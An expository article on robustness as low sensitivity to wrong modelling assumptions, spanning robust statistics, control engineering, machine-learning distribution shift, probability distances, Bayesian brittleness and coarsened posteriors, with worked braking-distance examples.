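# Robustness defined as low sensitivity to wrong modelling assumptions

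## What it means to be robust to a wrong assumption

In statistics, control engineering and machine learning, a system is robust to a wrong assumption if its performance changes little when the assumption fails. Every system is designed with some assumptions about the data, the machine or the people involved. A surveyor who averages ten readings of a distance assumes that large errors are rare and fall equally often above and below the true distance. An engineer who tunes an autopilot assumes certain equations for the aircraft's motion, and a hospital that buys an image classifier assumes that its own scans resemble those in the training set. Such assumptions are rarely exactly true. Some designs still perform almost as well when they are wrong, while others fail badly, and the definition is meant to state that difference precisely.

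This definition of robustness has four parts. The *assumed model*, which control engineers call the nominal model, is the description of data, dynamics or behaviour that the system was designed for. The *mismatch* is the difference between the assumed model and reality. The third part is the system itself, which stays the same whatever the mismatch. The fourth is a measure of performance, such as an error, a loss or a distance. *Sensitivity* is how much performance changes for a given mismatch, and a system is robust if its sensitivity is low.

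In a simple example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its designers assume that the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, μ, is 0.7. If it brakes as hard as the grip allows, and ignoring the driver's reaction time, it stops in v²/(2μg) metres, where v is the speed and g = 9.81 m/s² is gravitational acceleration. That comes to 29.1 m. The car keeps a gap of 35 m to any obstacle ahead, so if the assumption is right, it stops with almost 6 m to spare. Here the assumed model is the number 0.7, the mismatch is the difference between 0.7 and the actual road's coefficient of friction, and the performance is the stopping distance.

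The assumed friction could be wrong for quite different reasons, but the arithmetic is the same in each case. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications for flight control systems, which list errors in the mathematical model and its data; changes due to weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear; and mistakes in maintenance. For the car, these would be a bad measurement of the road, rain or bald tyres, and a mechanic who fits the wrong tyres.

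### Definitions from statistics and control

The best-known short definition comes from Peter Huber, the statistician whose 1964 work gave the field its first formal theory. In their textbook *Robust Statistics* (second edition, 2009), he and Elvezio Ronchetti take robustness to mean "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". Statistical assumptions, they write, are mathematically convenient rationalisations of fuzzy knowledge, and statisticians justify them by appealing to a vague continuity principle that a minor error in the model should cause only a minor error in the conclusions. This principle sometimes fails, even for some of the most common procedures. Robustness in Huber's sense makes the principle a requirement that statisticians can check.

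Huber was most concerned with the assumed shape of a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible outcome, or range of outcomes, is. Statisticians usually assume that measurement errors follow the normal or Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which small errors are common and very large ones almost impossible. Huber and Ronchetti mainly study what happens when the true distribution has a slightly different shape, and they remark that statisticians know much less about failures of the other standard assumptions.

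Low sensitivity was only part of what Huber wanted from a statistical method. Cook, in *Robust statistics*, lists his three demands: the method should work nearly as well as possible when the assumed model is right, small deviations from the model should harm it only slightly, and somewhat larger ones should not cause a catastrophe. Loh's lecture slides label these efficiency, stability and breakdown. In his list, Huber uses the word "robust" only for the second demand, but many later writers use it for all three. Ronchetti, in *Robust inference*, for instance, describes the field's aim as procedures that stay reliable and reasonably efficient close to the assumed model.

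Control engineers define robustness differently. Lehtomaki and colleagues define the robustness of a feedback system as the extent to which the mathematical description of its loop can vary from the nominal design values before the system loses stability. A feedback system measures what it controls and corrects it, as a thermostat does. It is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. The performance measure therefore has only two values, stable and unstable, and robustness is the distance reality can depart from the design before the system becomes unstable. Huber's definition does not include such a distance, because it covers only small deviations.

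Lehtomaki and colleagues also point out that a model of a physical system holds only for a certain range of inputs. They complain that engineers rarely state this range alongside the model, and that no rule in systems theory requires them to.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

By the 2020s machine learning had many separate concepts of robustness and no common definition. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of around 370 papers, found the notion ill-defined. The general definition they report is insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters, the numbers inside the model, but most of the work they describe concerns changes to its inputs. A system can easily be robust to one and not the other.

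The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, proposed a scheme that removes this sort of confusion. Anyone who calls something robust has to fill in four places:

- the *target*, the thing that should stay stable
- the *modifier*, the thing that changes
- the *domain*, the set of changes to the modifier that count
- the *tolerance*, how much change in the target is acceptable

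The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with target T, modifier M, domain D and tolerance α, the condition is

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The function d measures how far apart two values of the target are. The expression do(M = m), from the study of causation, means intervening to set the modifier to the value m. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, since it is enough that the target *would* change little if someone did.

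In the car example, the target is the stopping distance and the modifier is the friction. Suppose the domain runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the tolerance is the 5.9 m between the normal stopping distance and the obstacle. The car is robust, because at friction 0.6 it needs 34.0 m to stop, which is 4.9 m more than normal. If the domain extends down to 0.5, the same car is not robust, because it needs 40.8 m at that friction.

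If d is an ordinary distance function, the formula counts improvements as well as losses. On a road with unusually high friction of 1.0, the car would stop in 20.4 m, which is 8.7 m shorter, and the formula would classify it as not robust because of that improvement. A designer who cares only about harm has to replace d with a measure that ignores improvements.

Every value in the domain also counts equally, however unlikely it is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from uncertainty quantification, which weights situations by their probability. Suppose the car meets ice, with friction 0.1, on one drive in ten thousand. Ice then adds less than two centimetres to its average stopping distance. But if the domain includes ice, the car is not robust, because it needs about 204 m to stop on that one drive.

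The scheme covers more than wrong assumptions, because its modifier can be anything, including the choice of training algorithm. For robustness to a wrong assumption, the modifier is something the designers assumed, and the baseline is the performance they would get if the assumption were true.

Leaving one of the places empty has practical consequences, most visibly in law. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Act supplies no parameters, metrics or thresholds. According to the paper, the technical report that the EU has adopted on the robustness of neural networks describes robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances. No useful system could satisfy a definition with such an unlimited domain because, as Freiesleben and Grote note, every model's performance drops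 under some conditions. The target also needs to be specified carefully. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with a detector of shoplifters. The filter should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms in order to miss few thieves. A change in the data could make either the rate of misses or the rate of false alarms much worse without affecting the other.

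Newer definitions in machine learning tend to name a domain and a tolerance. A typical example is *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), which focuses mainly on whether predictive performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input.

### Three readings of sensitivity

With all four places filled in, "performance changes little" can still mean three things, and the car has a number for each.

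One reading of sensitivity is the *slope* at the assumed model, or how fast performance changes as reality begins to depart from that model. The derivative of v²/(2μg) with respect to μ is −v²/(2μ²g), so at friction 0.7 the stopping distance grows by about 0.42 m for each 0.01 of friction lost. This is the natural reading of Huber's "small deviations".

Another measure is the *worst performance within a stated range*. Engineers and statisticians call such a range, or any other collection of possible realities, an *uncertainty set*. If friction is between 0.6 and 0.8, the longest stopping distance is 34.0 m, at 0.6. Freiesleben and Grote's condition uses this measure and is met when the worst performance is within the tolerance.

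The last reading of robustness is the *distance to failure*, or *margin*, which is the smallest mismatch that makes the system fail. The car hits the obstacle when its stopping distance, v²/(2μg), exceeds 35 m, which happens when the friction coefficient μ is below 0.58. The margin is therefore about 0.12. Lehtomaki and colleagues define robustness this way, with instability as the failure.

All three figures describe the same curve, but none can replace the others. Extrapolating from the slope at 0.7 suggests that the car would be safe until friction fell to about 0.56, but the curve steepens as the road gets more slippery, so the collision happens at a higher friction. A slope describes sensitivity only near the assumed model and becomes less reliable farther from it.

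*Robust statistics* (Hampel, 2001) describes a statistical concept for each reading. The influence function, a kind of derivative, measures the slope. In Huber's minimax theory, the best method is the one with the best worst case over a whole neighbourhood of the assumed model. The breakdown point is the largest fraction of arbitrary errors that a method tolerates before it becomes useless. Hampel advises looking at the breakdown point first, then at the details of local behaviour.

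His advice makes sense because the readings can rank two designs in opposite orders. We can call the car above the anti-lock car, since it always brakes at the limit of the available grip. A fixed-force car travels at the same speed with the same 35 m gap, but its brakes apply a constant force that slows it by 6.2 m/s² as long as friction is at least 0.632. Below that value the wheels lock, and we assume that a sliding tyre keeps only 80 percent of the grip. A third design, the slow car, has anti-lock brakes, drives at 18 m/s and keeps a gap of only 26 m.

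| Design | Stop at friction 0.7 | Added distance per 0.01 of friction lost | Longest stop, friction 0.6 to 0.8 | Hits the obstacle below friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock car (20 m/s, 35 m gap) | 29.1 m | 0.42 m | 34.0 m | 0.58 |
| Fixed-force car (20 m/s, 35 m gap) | 32.3 m | 0 m | 42.5 m | 0.63 |
| Slow car (18 m/s, 26 m gap) | 23.6 m | 0.34 m | 27.5 m | 0.64 |

The fixed-force car has a perfect score on slope, because its stopping distance does not depend on the road near friction 0.7. Tests on slightly better and slightly worse roads would show no sensitivity. But the car is clearly worse than the anti-lock car on both worst case and margin, because its stopping distance jumps from 32.3 m to about 40 m just below friction 0.632, and this jump cannot be predicted from the slope.

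Which car is less sensitive depends on the range of friction considered as much as on how the definition is read. Between friction 0.65 and 0.75, the fixed-force car needs no extra stopping distance, while the anti-lock car needs up to 2.2 m more. If the range is widened to 0.6 to 0.8, the fixed-force car needs up to 10.2 m more and the anti-lock car up to 4.9 m. Two engineers could therefore disagree about which car is less sensitive only because one of them had drier roads in mind.

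The worst case and the margin rank the slow car and the anti-lock car differently. The slow car's longest stop is 6.5 m shorter, but it leaves a smaller gap, so it hits the obstacle on a road where the anti-lock car still stops in time. If we measured performance by the clear road left after stopping, the two rankings would agree again, because at friction 0.6 the anti-lock car would have 1.0 m left and the slow car would be 1.5 m short.

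One response is to require robustness in more than one sense at once. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial on wireless systems, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) write the cost as h(ξ), where ξ is the uncertain factor. They require that a small change in ξ from its true value cause only a small change in h, and that h(ξ) stay at or below a threshold t for every ξ in the uncertainty set. With t = 35 m and friction between 0.6 and 0.8, the anti-lock car meets both conditions. The fixed-force car meets neither, because it exceeds the threshold and, if the true friction is 0.632, the slightest loss of grip adds 8 m.

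Wang and colleagues also distinguish robustness from adaptivity, using the example of driving in fog. A driver who senses how thick the fog is and adjusts the fog lights is adapting, while one who drives slowly in any fog relies on robustness, which needs no new information. A car that measured the road's friction and lengthened its gap to match would also be adaptive, and probably better than all three designs above as long as the sensor worked.

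### Robustness, accuracy and generalisation

A short stopping distance at friction 0.7 is good performance under the assumed model, not robustness. The fixed-force car performs worse than the anti-lock car on the assumed road but has the smaller slope there. In machine learning, performance and robustness are easier to confuse because a third property, generalisation, lies between them. We need a few basic concepts to distinguish them.

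A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. It may be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one in a classifier, or the squared error in a temperature forecast. Developers usually want the average loss to be low over all the cases the system will meet, which are described by a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct answers.

Data are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., if every example comes from the same distribution and no example carries information about another. Repeated throws of one die are i.i.d., but successive frames of a film are not, because each frame resembles the one before it. Most learning theory assumes i.i.d. data. Freiesleben and Grote observe that developers mostly justify this assumption from knowledge of the field, since testing it statistically on high-dimensional data would require vast datasets.

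A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an input into an output through layers of simple operations. To train it, a program computes the loss on a batch of examples, finds the direction in which changing each parameter would reduce that loss, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats this many times. Developers then measure the average loss on test data not used in training. If the test data are i.i.d. draws from the same distribution as the training data, this average is a good estimate of the loss on new data from that distribution.

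Let P be the distribution the developers assume, Q the distribution of the data the system receives in use, and R_P and R_Q the system's average loss under each. A difference between P and Q is a *distribution shift*. Accuracy under the assumed model means R_P is low. Generalisation to fresh data of the same kind means R_P is close to the average loss on the training examples. Robustness, the only one of the three properties that involves Q, means R_Q is close to R_P for every Q in some stated set.

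The usual list of errors in machine learning shows the same gap. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists three. Approximation error arises because no function of the chosen type matches the truth exactly, estimation error because the training set is only a sample, and optimisation error because training may stop short of the best parameters. All three would remain even if the world matched P perfectly, and a system with almost none of them could still fail under Q. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that diagnosed an eye disease from photographs as well as certified specialists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light.

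A model can also satisfy the formal condition and still perform badly. A program that diagnoses by tossing a coin is wrong half the time under every distribution, so its expected loss never changes and it satisfies the condition with a tolerance of zero. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this by making good i.i.d. generalisation a precondition, since they think it makes sense to analyse a model's robustness only once it performs well under training conditions. Huber also excludes the coin by requiring efficiency at the assumed model.

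Two recent papers question whether the separation is worth keeping. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compares models' benchmark scores with their resilience to variations in how they are run on the task. Performance explained 92.4 percent of the variance in robustness, and the paper concludes that robustness on a task is likely to arise by itself as models approach the upper limit of that task. Part of this is arithmetic, because a score near the limit leaves little room for inconsistency. A model that answers 99 percent of questions correctly under each of two wordings can give conflicting answers on at most 2 percent of them. The finding helps predict whether rephrasing a question will change a strong model's answers, but it helps much less with a Q on which nobody has measured the score, as in the Thai clinics.

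I think the objection in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) is more fundamental because it concerns the assumed model itself.

The paper takes the safety engineer's view that a failure under odd or extreme inputs shows that someone described the operating conditions badly. Makers of airborne software already treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. The paper therefore proposes including odd inputs in the assumed distribution from the start and splitting the resulting error into R = R(r) + R(g), where R(r) is the part due to failures of robustness and R(g) is the remainder.

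On a wet road with friction 0.55, the anti-lock car needs 37.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle. This is a failure of robustness if its designers assumed a dry road. If their assumed model included rain, the same collision is a design error, because the gap was too short for the stated conditions. The distinction between robustness and accuracy therefore depends on where the designers set the limits of their assumed model, which makes it hard to apply to deep networks, whose developers may never have set any.

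## How the distance between model and reality is measured

In the car example, the mismatch was a difference between two numbers. Most assumed models in statistics and machine learning are whole probability distributions, and there are many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten of them and show that a sequence of distributions can approach a limit under one distance and not under another. So a system can be robust to every small mismatch under one distance and fragile under another. (Control engineers, who compare machines rather than distributions, have a distance of their own, the gap metric.)

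### Four distances

As before, P is the assumed distribution and Q the real one.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q lies between 0 and 1. It can be defined as the fraction of pairs that differ when values drawn from P are matched with values drawn from Q so that as many pairs as possible are equal. Since the size of the differences does not matter, an error counts as small if it affects few values, however badly. Contamination, where a small fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source, is an error of this kind.

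The *Wasserstein-1 distance* uses the same pairs but measures how far apart they are. It is the lowest average distance that any matching can achieve:

W(P, Q) = inf E|X − Y|, where X follows P and Y follows Q.

For distributions of a single number, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. By this measure, a modelling error is small if it moves the values only a little on average.

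The *Prokhorov distance* is the smallest ε for which

P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ε for every set B,

where B^ε contains every point within ε of B. In terms of pairs, there is a matching in which at most a fraction ε of the pairs are more than ε apart. The Prokhorov distance therefore forgives large errors in a few values as well as small errors in all of them.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the probability densities p and q:

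KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx.

The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of how much more probable each observation is under the true distribution Q than under the assumed model P. It is the average evidence that one observation provides against the model. The evidence from independent observations adds up, so an error is small in this sense if it takes a lot of data to detect. The divergence is not a true distance, because KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ. It is infinite if an event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

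### Outliers and rounding

Suppose the assumed model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one case, 99 percent of the values follow the model, but a faulty sensor reports the other 1 percent as exactly 1000. In another, every value follows the model, but the instrument rounds it to two decimals.

| Distance | 1% of values equal 1000 | All values rounded to two decimals |
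|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Prokhorov | 0.01 | at most 0.005 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 10 | at most 0.005 |
| KL(P‖Q) | about 0.01 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P) | infinite | infinite |

With the faulty sensor, only one pair in a hundred differs, so total variation is 0.01. Those pairs are about 1000 apart, so the average distance is about 0.01 × 1000 = 10. KL(P‖Q) is an average over the assumed model P, which never produces the value 1000. Everywhere else, the density of Q is 99 percent of the density of P, so the divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. KL(Q‖P) is infinite because Q gives the value 1000 a probability of 0.01, while P is continuous and gives any single value a probability of zero. If the faulty readings scattered around 1000 with a standard deviation of 1, KL(Q‖P) would be finite, at about 5,000.

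Rounding data to two decimals changes no value by more than 0.005. But the total variation distance between a continuous model and the distribution of the rounded data is 1, the maximum, because the event "the number has at most two decimals" has probability 0 under the model and 1 in reality.

The appropriate distance depends on how the system uses the data. If the system's loss always lies between 0 and 1, as a classifier's error rate does, the average loss cannot change by more than the total variation. The faulty sensor can therefore add at most one percentage point to the error rate. Total variation does not limit the error of a program that averages the readings, and the faulty sensor moves that program's answer from 0 to 10. The Wasserstein distance W does give a limit if the loss changes by at most L for each unit change in a value, because the average loss then changes by at most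 L × W.

Rounding hardly affects an average, but it would affect a program that uses readings to tell objects apart and assumes no two are identical. Under the normal model, ties never happen, but after rounding, thirty readings contain about 1.2 matching pairs on average.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units. The faulty sensor's is 10 if the readings are in metres and 1,000 if they are converted to centimetres, whereas its total variation is 0.01 in any units. Gibbs and Su also repeat an example in which the Prokhorov and Wasserstein distances disagree. Let a fraction 1/n of the values equal n and the rest equal zero. As n grows, the Prokhorov distance between this distribution and one with only zeros shrinks towards 0, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1, because the outliers get larger as fast as they get rarer. The two distances cannot disagree in this way if all values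 lie within a bounded range.

Once designers have chosen a distance, they can use all distributions within some radius of P as an uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes this approach for decision problems. In Bayesian inference, however, the statistician cannot choose the distance because the method already contains one.

### What a Bayesian learns from a wrong model

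A Bayesian statistician starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter θ. Multiplying the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each θ, and rescaling the result to add up to one gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution. The model is misspecified if no value of θ matches reality. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that misspecification is generally more troublesome than a bad prior, because more data reduces the influence of the prior but not that of a wrong model.

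More data still make the posterior narrower. For n independent observations, the likelihood is a product of n terms, so its logarithm is a sum, and for large n this sum is close to n times its average under Q. The average equals a constant minus KL(Q‖P_θ), where P_θ is the model's distribution for parameter θ. The posterior is therefore roughly proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−n · KL(Q‖P_θ)).

If one parameter's divergence exceeds another's by only 0.001, its weight relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 observations. As observations accumulate, nearly all the probability ends up close to the parameter with the smallest divergence. Berk proved this in 1966 for cases where there is a single closest parameter and the model meets certain regularity conditions. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) restates these requirements.

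The closest parameter in this sense may be a poor basis for a decision. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, show that if the assumed model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the closest version always has the real mean and standard deviation, whatever the statistician wants to know. In the faulty-sensor example (with the outliers scattered slightly, so that the divergence is finite), the posterior settles on a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 99.5. This distribution is exactly right for predicting the total of a great many readings but useless for predicting the next one, because it gives a probability of about 2 percent to the range from −3 to 3, where almost 99 percent of real readings fall.

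Owhadi and colleagues use the example of rare events. Under a normal distribution, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about two in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give it a probability of 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. They concede that anyone with a moderate amount of data would notice such an extreme case. But real data could look normal in the middle and have much fatter tails that a sample of reasonable size may not reveal.

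The posterior's width can also be wrong. Under a correct model with plenty of data, a 95 percent credible interval (a range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability) contains the true parameter in about 95 percent of repeated studies. Jewson explains that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified. Suppose a statistician estimates a mean and assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is 2. The posterior is then half as wide as it should be, and its 95 percent intervals contain the true mean only 67 percent of the time, whatever the sample size.

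One repair, *tempering*, widens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. In this example, w = 1/4 gives exactly the right width. When a model has several parameters, in general no single w corrects the width for all of them.

Tempering gives the prior more weight but otherwise leaves the centre of the posterior where it was. To move the centre, statisticians have to replace either the model or the divergence. The traditional solution is a model with heavier tails, under which outliers are less surprising. Newer methods replace the log-likelihood with another loss. *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification* identifies the log-likelihood as the source of the standard posterior's sensitivity. The negative logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a few observations that are nearly impossible under the model can outweigh all the others. Statisticians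 who use a new loss also have to calibrate its scale, because doubling the loss narrows the posterior without changing which parameter is best.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (Frazier and Knoblauch, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, a posterior that converges to the mixture of parameters with the best predictions, even if that mixture contains more than one parameter. Suppose half the data are normally distributed around −2 and half around 2, both with standard deviation 1, while the model assumes a single normal distribution around θ with the same standard deviation. The standard posterior settles on θ = 0, where there are few data, whereas the new one puts half its weight on −2 and half on 2. The new posterior still narrows to the true parameter when the model is right, but when the model is wrong in a way that matters, some spread remains however much data arrive.

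### When a neural network computes the posterior

Many scientific models are simulators, programs that produce artificial data but provide no formula for the likelihood. In *neural posterior estimation*, researchers draw many parameter values from the prior, run the simulator on each, and train a neural network to predict the distribution of the parameters from the simulated data. They then apply the network to the real data.

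A wrong simulator causes more trouble here than a wrong likelihood does in classical inference. Classical sampling methods still find the parameter closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a result that *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls "wrong-yet-interpretable". The neural estimate, however, may not be an accurate posterior. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, attribute this to extrapolation. The network usually receives summaries of the data, and a wrong simulator may never produce summaries like the real ones. An epidemic simulator that can produce only one wave of infection gives the network no training examples for an outbreak with two.

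Kelly and colleagues propose weighting the simulations so that training concentrates on those whose summaries are near the observed ones, and then fitting a version of the neural posterior designed for misspecification. Draws from a broad prior can also produce extreme summaries that make the network less accurate near the real data, and weighting helps with this too. But if the simulator cannot produce a two-wave outbreak, weighting cannot create one, so the robust fit is still necessary.

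### The brittleness theorem

Owhadi and colleagues proved that, for two of the distances above, total variation and Prokhorov, a tiny error in the model can still lead to very wrong conclusions. In the worst case, two statisticians whose models are arbitrarily close can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

Their theorem concerns a quantity of interest Φ, such as the mean of the real distribution. It covers every perturbed version of a model and prior in which each distribution lies within a distance η of the original. Data have finite precision, so the statistician learns only that each observation lies within δ of a recorded value. The theorem's main condition is that, as δ shrinks to zero, so does the largest probability that any distribution in the model gives to any interval of radius δ. Most continuous models satisfy this, including the normal distribution if its standard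 deviation cannot come arbitrarily close to zero, but a model of a coin toss does not, because the probability of heads stays the same at any precision.

Under this condition, for every η > 0 there is a precision δ(η) > 0 such that, at any finer precision, the perturbed models' posterior estimates of Φ span at least the full range of values Φ takes under the original prior. The same δ(η) works for every sample size and every dataset. For example, if the original model allows any mean between 0 and 1, some perturbed model gives a posterior estimate close to 0 and another gives one close to 1.

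The theorem takes its limits in a fixed order, starting with the perturbation size η, then a precision δ(η) fine enough for that η, and then the sample size. Since δ(η) does not depend on the sample size, collecting more data at that precision does not help. But the theorem does not establish that brittleness persists if the precision stays fixed while η shrinks. For example, if standard normal readings are rounded to two decimals, a reading of 0.00 has a probability of about 0.004. A perturbation smaller than that in total variation can make this reading less likely, but not impossible.

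The proof uses this possibility of making data impossible. In the paper's illustration, values lie between 0 and 1, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 controls whether they tend to be low or high, and all values of θ are equally probable in advance. The only observation is 0.5. Under model *a*, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model *b* is identical except that, unless θ is at least 0.999, the density is a billion times lower in a narrow gap around 0.5. The observation falls in this gap, so it is extremely improbable under nearly every θ. The values of θ from 0.999 up have a prior probability of only 0.001 and fit the observation badly, but their posterior probability is now more than a thousand times that of all the others combined. Under these values, nearly all the probability lies near 1, so the estimate jumps from 0.5 to almost 1. Model *c*, in which the gap is absent only for the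 lowest values of θ, gives an estimate near 0.

The likelihood of a dataset is a product with one factor for each observation. If the model gives one observation a probability of almost zero, the likelihood of the whole dataset is also almost zero, however many other observations there are.

Switching to another distance would not exclude model *b*. The gap can be as narrow as the precision of the data allows, and narrowing it brings model *b* closer to model *a* in total variation, Prokhorov and Wasserstein distance. Even the divergence from *a* to *b* is only about 20 times the probability of the gap.

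One objection is that nobody would choose model *b*, because placing its gap exactly where the observation later falls would require knowing the data in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so accepting the objection would mean dismissing the whole method. They agree that one could instead measure robustness by how much the posterior varies over datasets that might have occurred. This seems the fairer test of a model that a statistician wrote down before seeing the data.

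The paper also has an example without near-impossible data. It estimates the probability that a value exceeds 0.75, given the prior information that the mean is 0.375 on average. Before any data arrive, the highest possible estimate is 0.5. If the models can give the observed data between half and twice the probability that a reference model does, the highest posterior estimate rises to 0.8. With a factor of ten, it rises to 0.99. A tolerance applied to each observation separately compounds, so even 1 percent per observation allows an estimate of 0.88 after 100 observations and over 0.999 after 500. If all models gave the data the same probability, the estimate would not change, but the statistician would learn nothing from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

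The companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), adds that the problem is more general and does not seem to come primarily from the Bayesian method.

### Conditioning on approximate data

A gap between model and reality can strongly affect a standard posterior because the posterior conditions on the observed data exactly. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) propose to relax this condition. They assume that ideal data follow the model and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted copy. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions only on the distribution of the ideal data lying within some distance R of the distribution of the observed data. Since nobody knows the exact amount of corruption, they give R a probability distribution.

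If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and R follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/m, the result is approximately a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power

1/(1 + n/m).

With few data, the power is close to 1 and the posterior changes little. As the number of observations grows, the posterior behaves as if there were at most about m of them.

Their simplest example concerns a laboratory experiment with two outcomes. The researchers want to know whether both are equally likely, and they give this hypothesis a prior probability of one half. If it is false, any other probability is equally plausible in advance. In truth the outcomes are equally likely, but small faults in the experiment shift the observed frequency to 0.51. The researchers expect faults to shift it by about 0.02. Near one half, the divergence is about twice the square of the shift,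 so they set 1/m = 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008, which makes m = 1,250. Miller and Dunson's formulas then give these probabilities for the true hypothesis, if the observed frequency is exactly 0.51:

| Trials | Standard posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 30,000 | 26% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% |

The standard posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls toward zero because the evidence against it, about 0.0002 per trial, accumulates over many trials. The coarsened posterior still gives a hypothesis low probability when the deviation is large enough. If the observed frequency is 0.56, a shift from 0.5 three times as large as expected, the coarsened posterior probability that both outcomes are equally likely is only about 0.4 percent after 100,000 trials.

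The same thing happens in more realistic models. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with slightly skewed distributions and fitted a model that assumes an unknown number of normally distributed groups. As the sample grew, the standard posterior added more and more groups to fit the skew, while the coarsened posterior stayed at two.

Miller and Dunson also prove that if the distribution of the data changes by a small amount in the chosen distance, the coarsened posterior changes little, even in the limit of infinite data. The chosen distance therefore still determines which errors count as small. With a distance such as Wasserstein, a narrow gap in the model barely affects the probability of a whole neighbourhood of datasets, so the trick behind the brittleness theorem has little effect. The tempered approximation gives less protection, because a density of exactly zero in the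 gap stays zero when raised to any positive power.

Coarsening keeps the posterior from ever narrowing to a point, even when the model is almost right, and it requires the analyst to choose m. In one simulation, Miller and Dunson set m using their knowledge of the truth, which they call cheating. In another, with 10,000 observations, any m between 100 and 1,200 gave much the same answer. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, object that tuning can require dozens of runs of a computationally intensive sampling algorithm. They also found simple cases in which coarsening fails, and note that it has no formal guarantee of selecting the correct model.

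The tempered version barely helps with the faulty sensor either. A statistician who knows that the standard deviation is 1 and estimates only the mean gets a posterior centred near 10, and with m = 1,250 it is still only about 0.03 wide. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) therefore uses total variation instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and gives a practical way to find the parameter that approximately maximizes the coarsened likelihood in large samples. Under total variation, the model with the true mean of 0 is only 0.01 away from the data, and that distance would be the same if the sensor reported a million instead of 1000.

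## Estimates from contaminated data

The faulty sensor's values of 1000 would be obvious in a plot. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey described a much milder error that nobody would notice, and showed that it was enough to overturn a standard recommendation.

### Tukey's comparison

Tukey's example compares two measures of how widely readings scatter. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre. The *mean deviation* is the average distance. Early in the twentieth century the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued for the mean deviation. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that on strictly normal data it is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation. *Efficiency* compares the variances of two estimates of the same quantity, so a scientist using the mean deviation needs about 114 readings to get the precision that the standard deviation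 achieves with 100.

Tukey then changed the data slightly. Most readings still came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but a small fraction came from one with the same mean and standard deviation 3. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, rescale the two measures so that they estimate the same quantity, and calculate their efficiencies for large samples. Their formulas give these values:

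| Share of readings with three times the standard deviation | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.175% | 100% |
| 0.8% | 135% |
| 5% | 203% |
| 10% | 190% |

The ranking reverses when about 0.2 percent of readings are contaminated. Tukey published a figure of 0.8 percent, which Stigler (2010) repeats. But Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that Huber corrected it to 0.18 percent, which agrees with Gerstenberger and Vogel's 0.175 percent.

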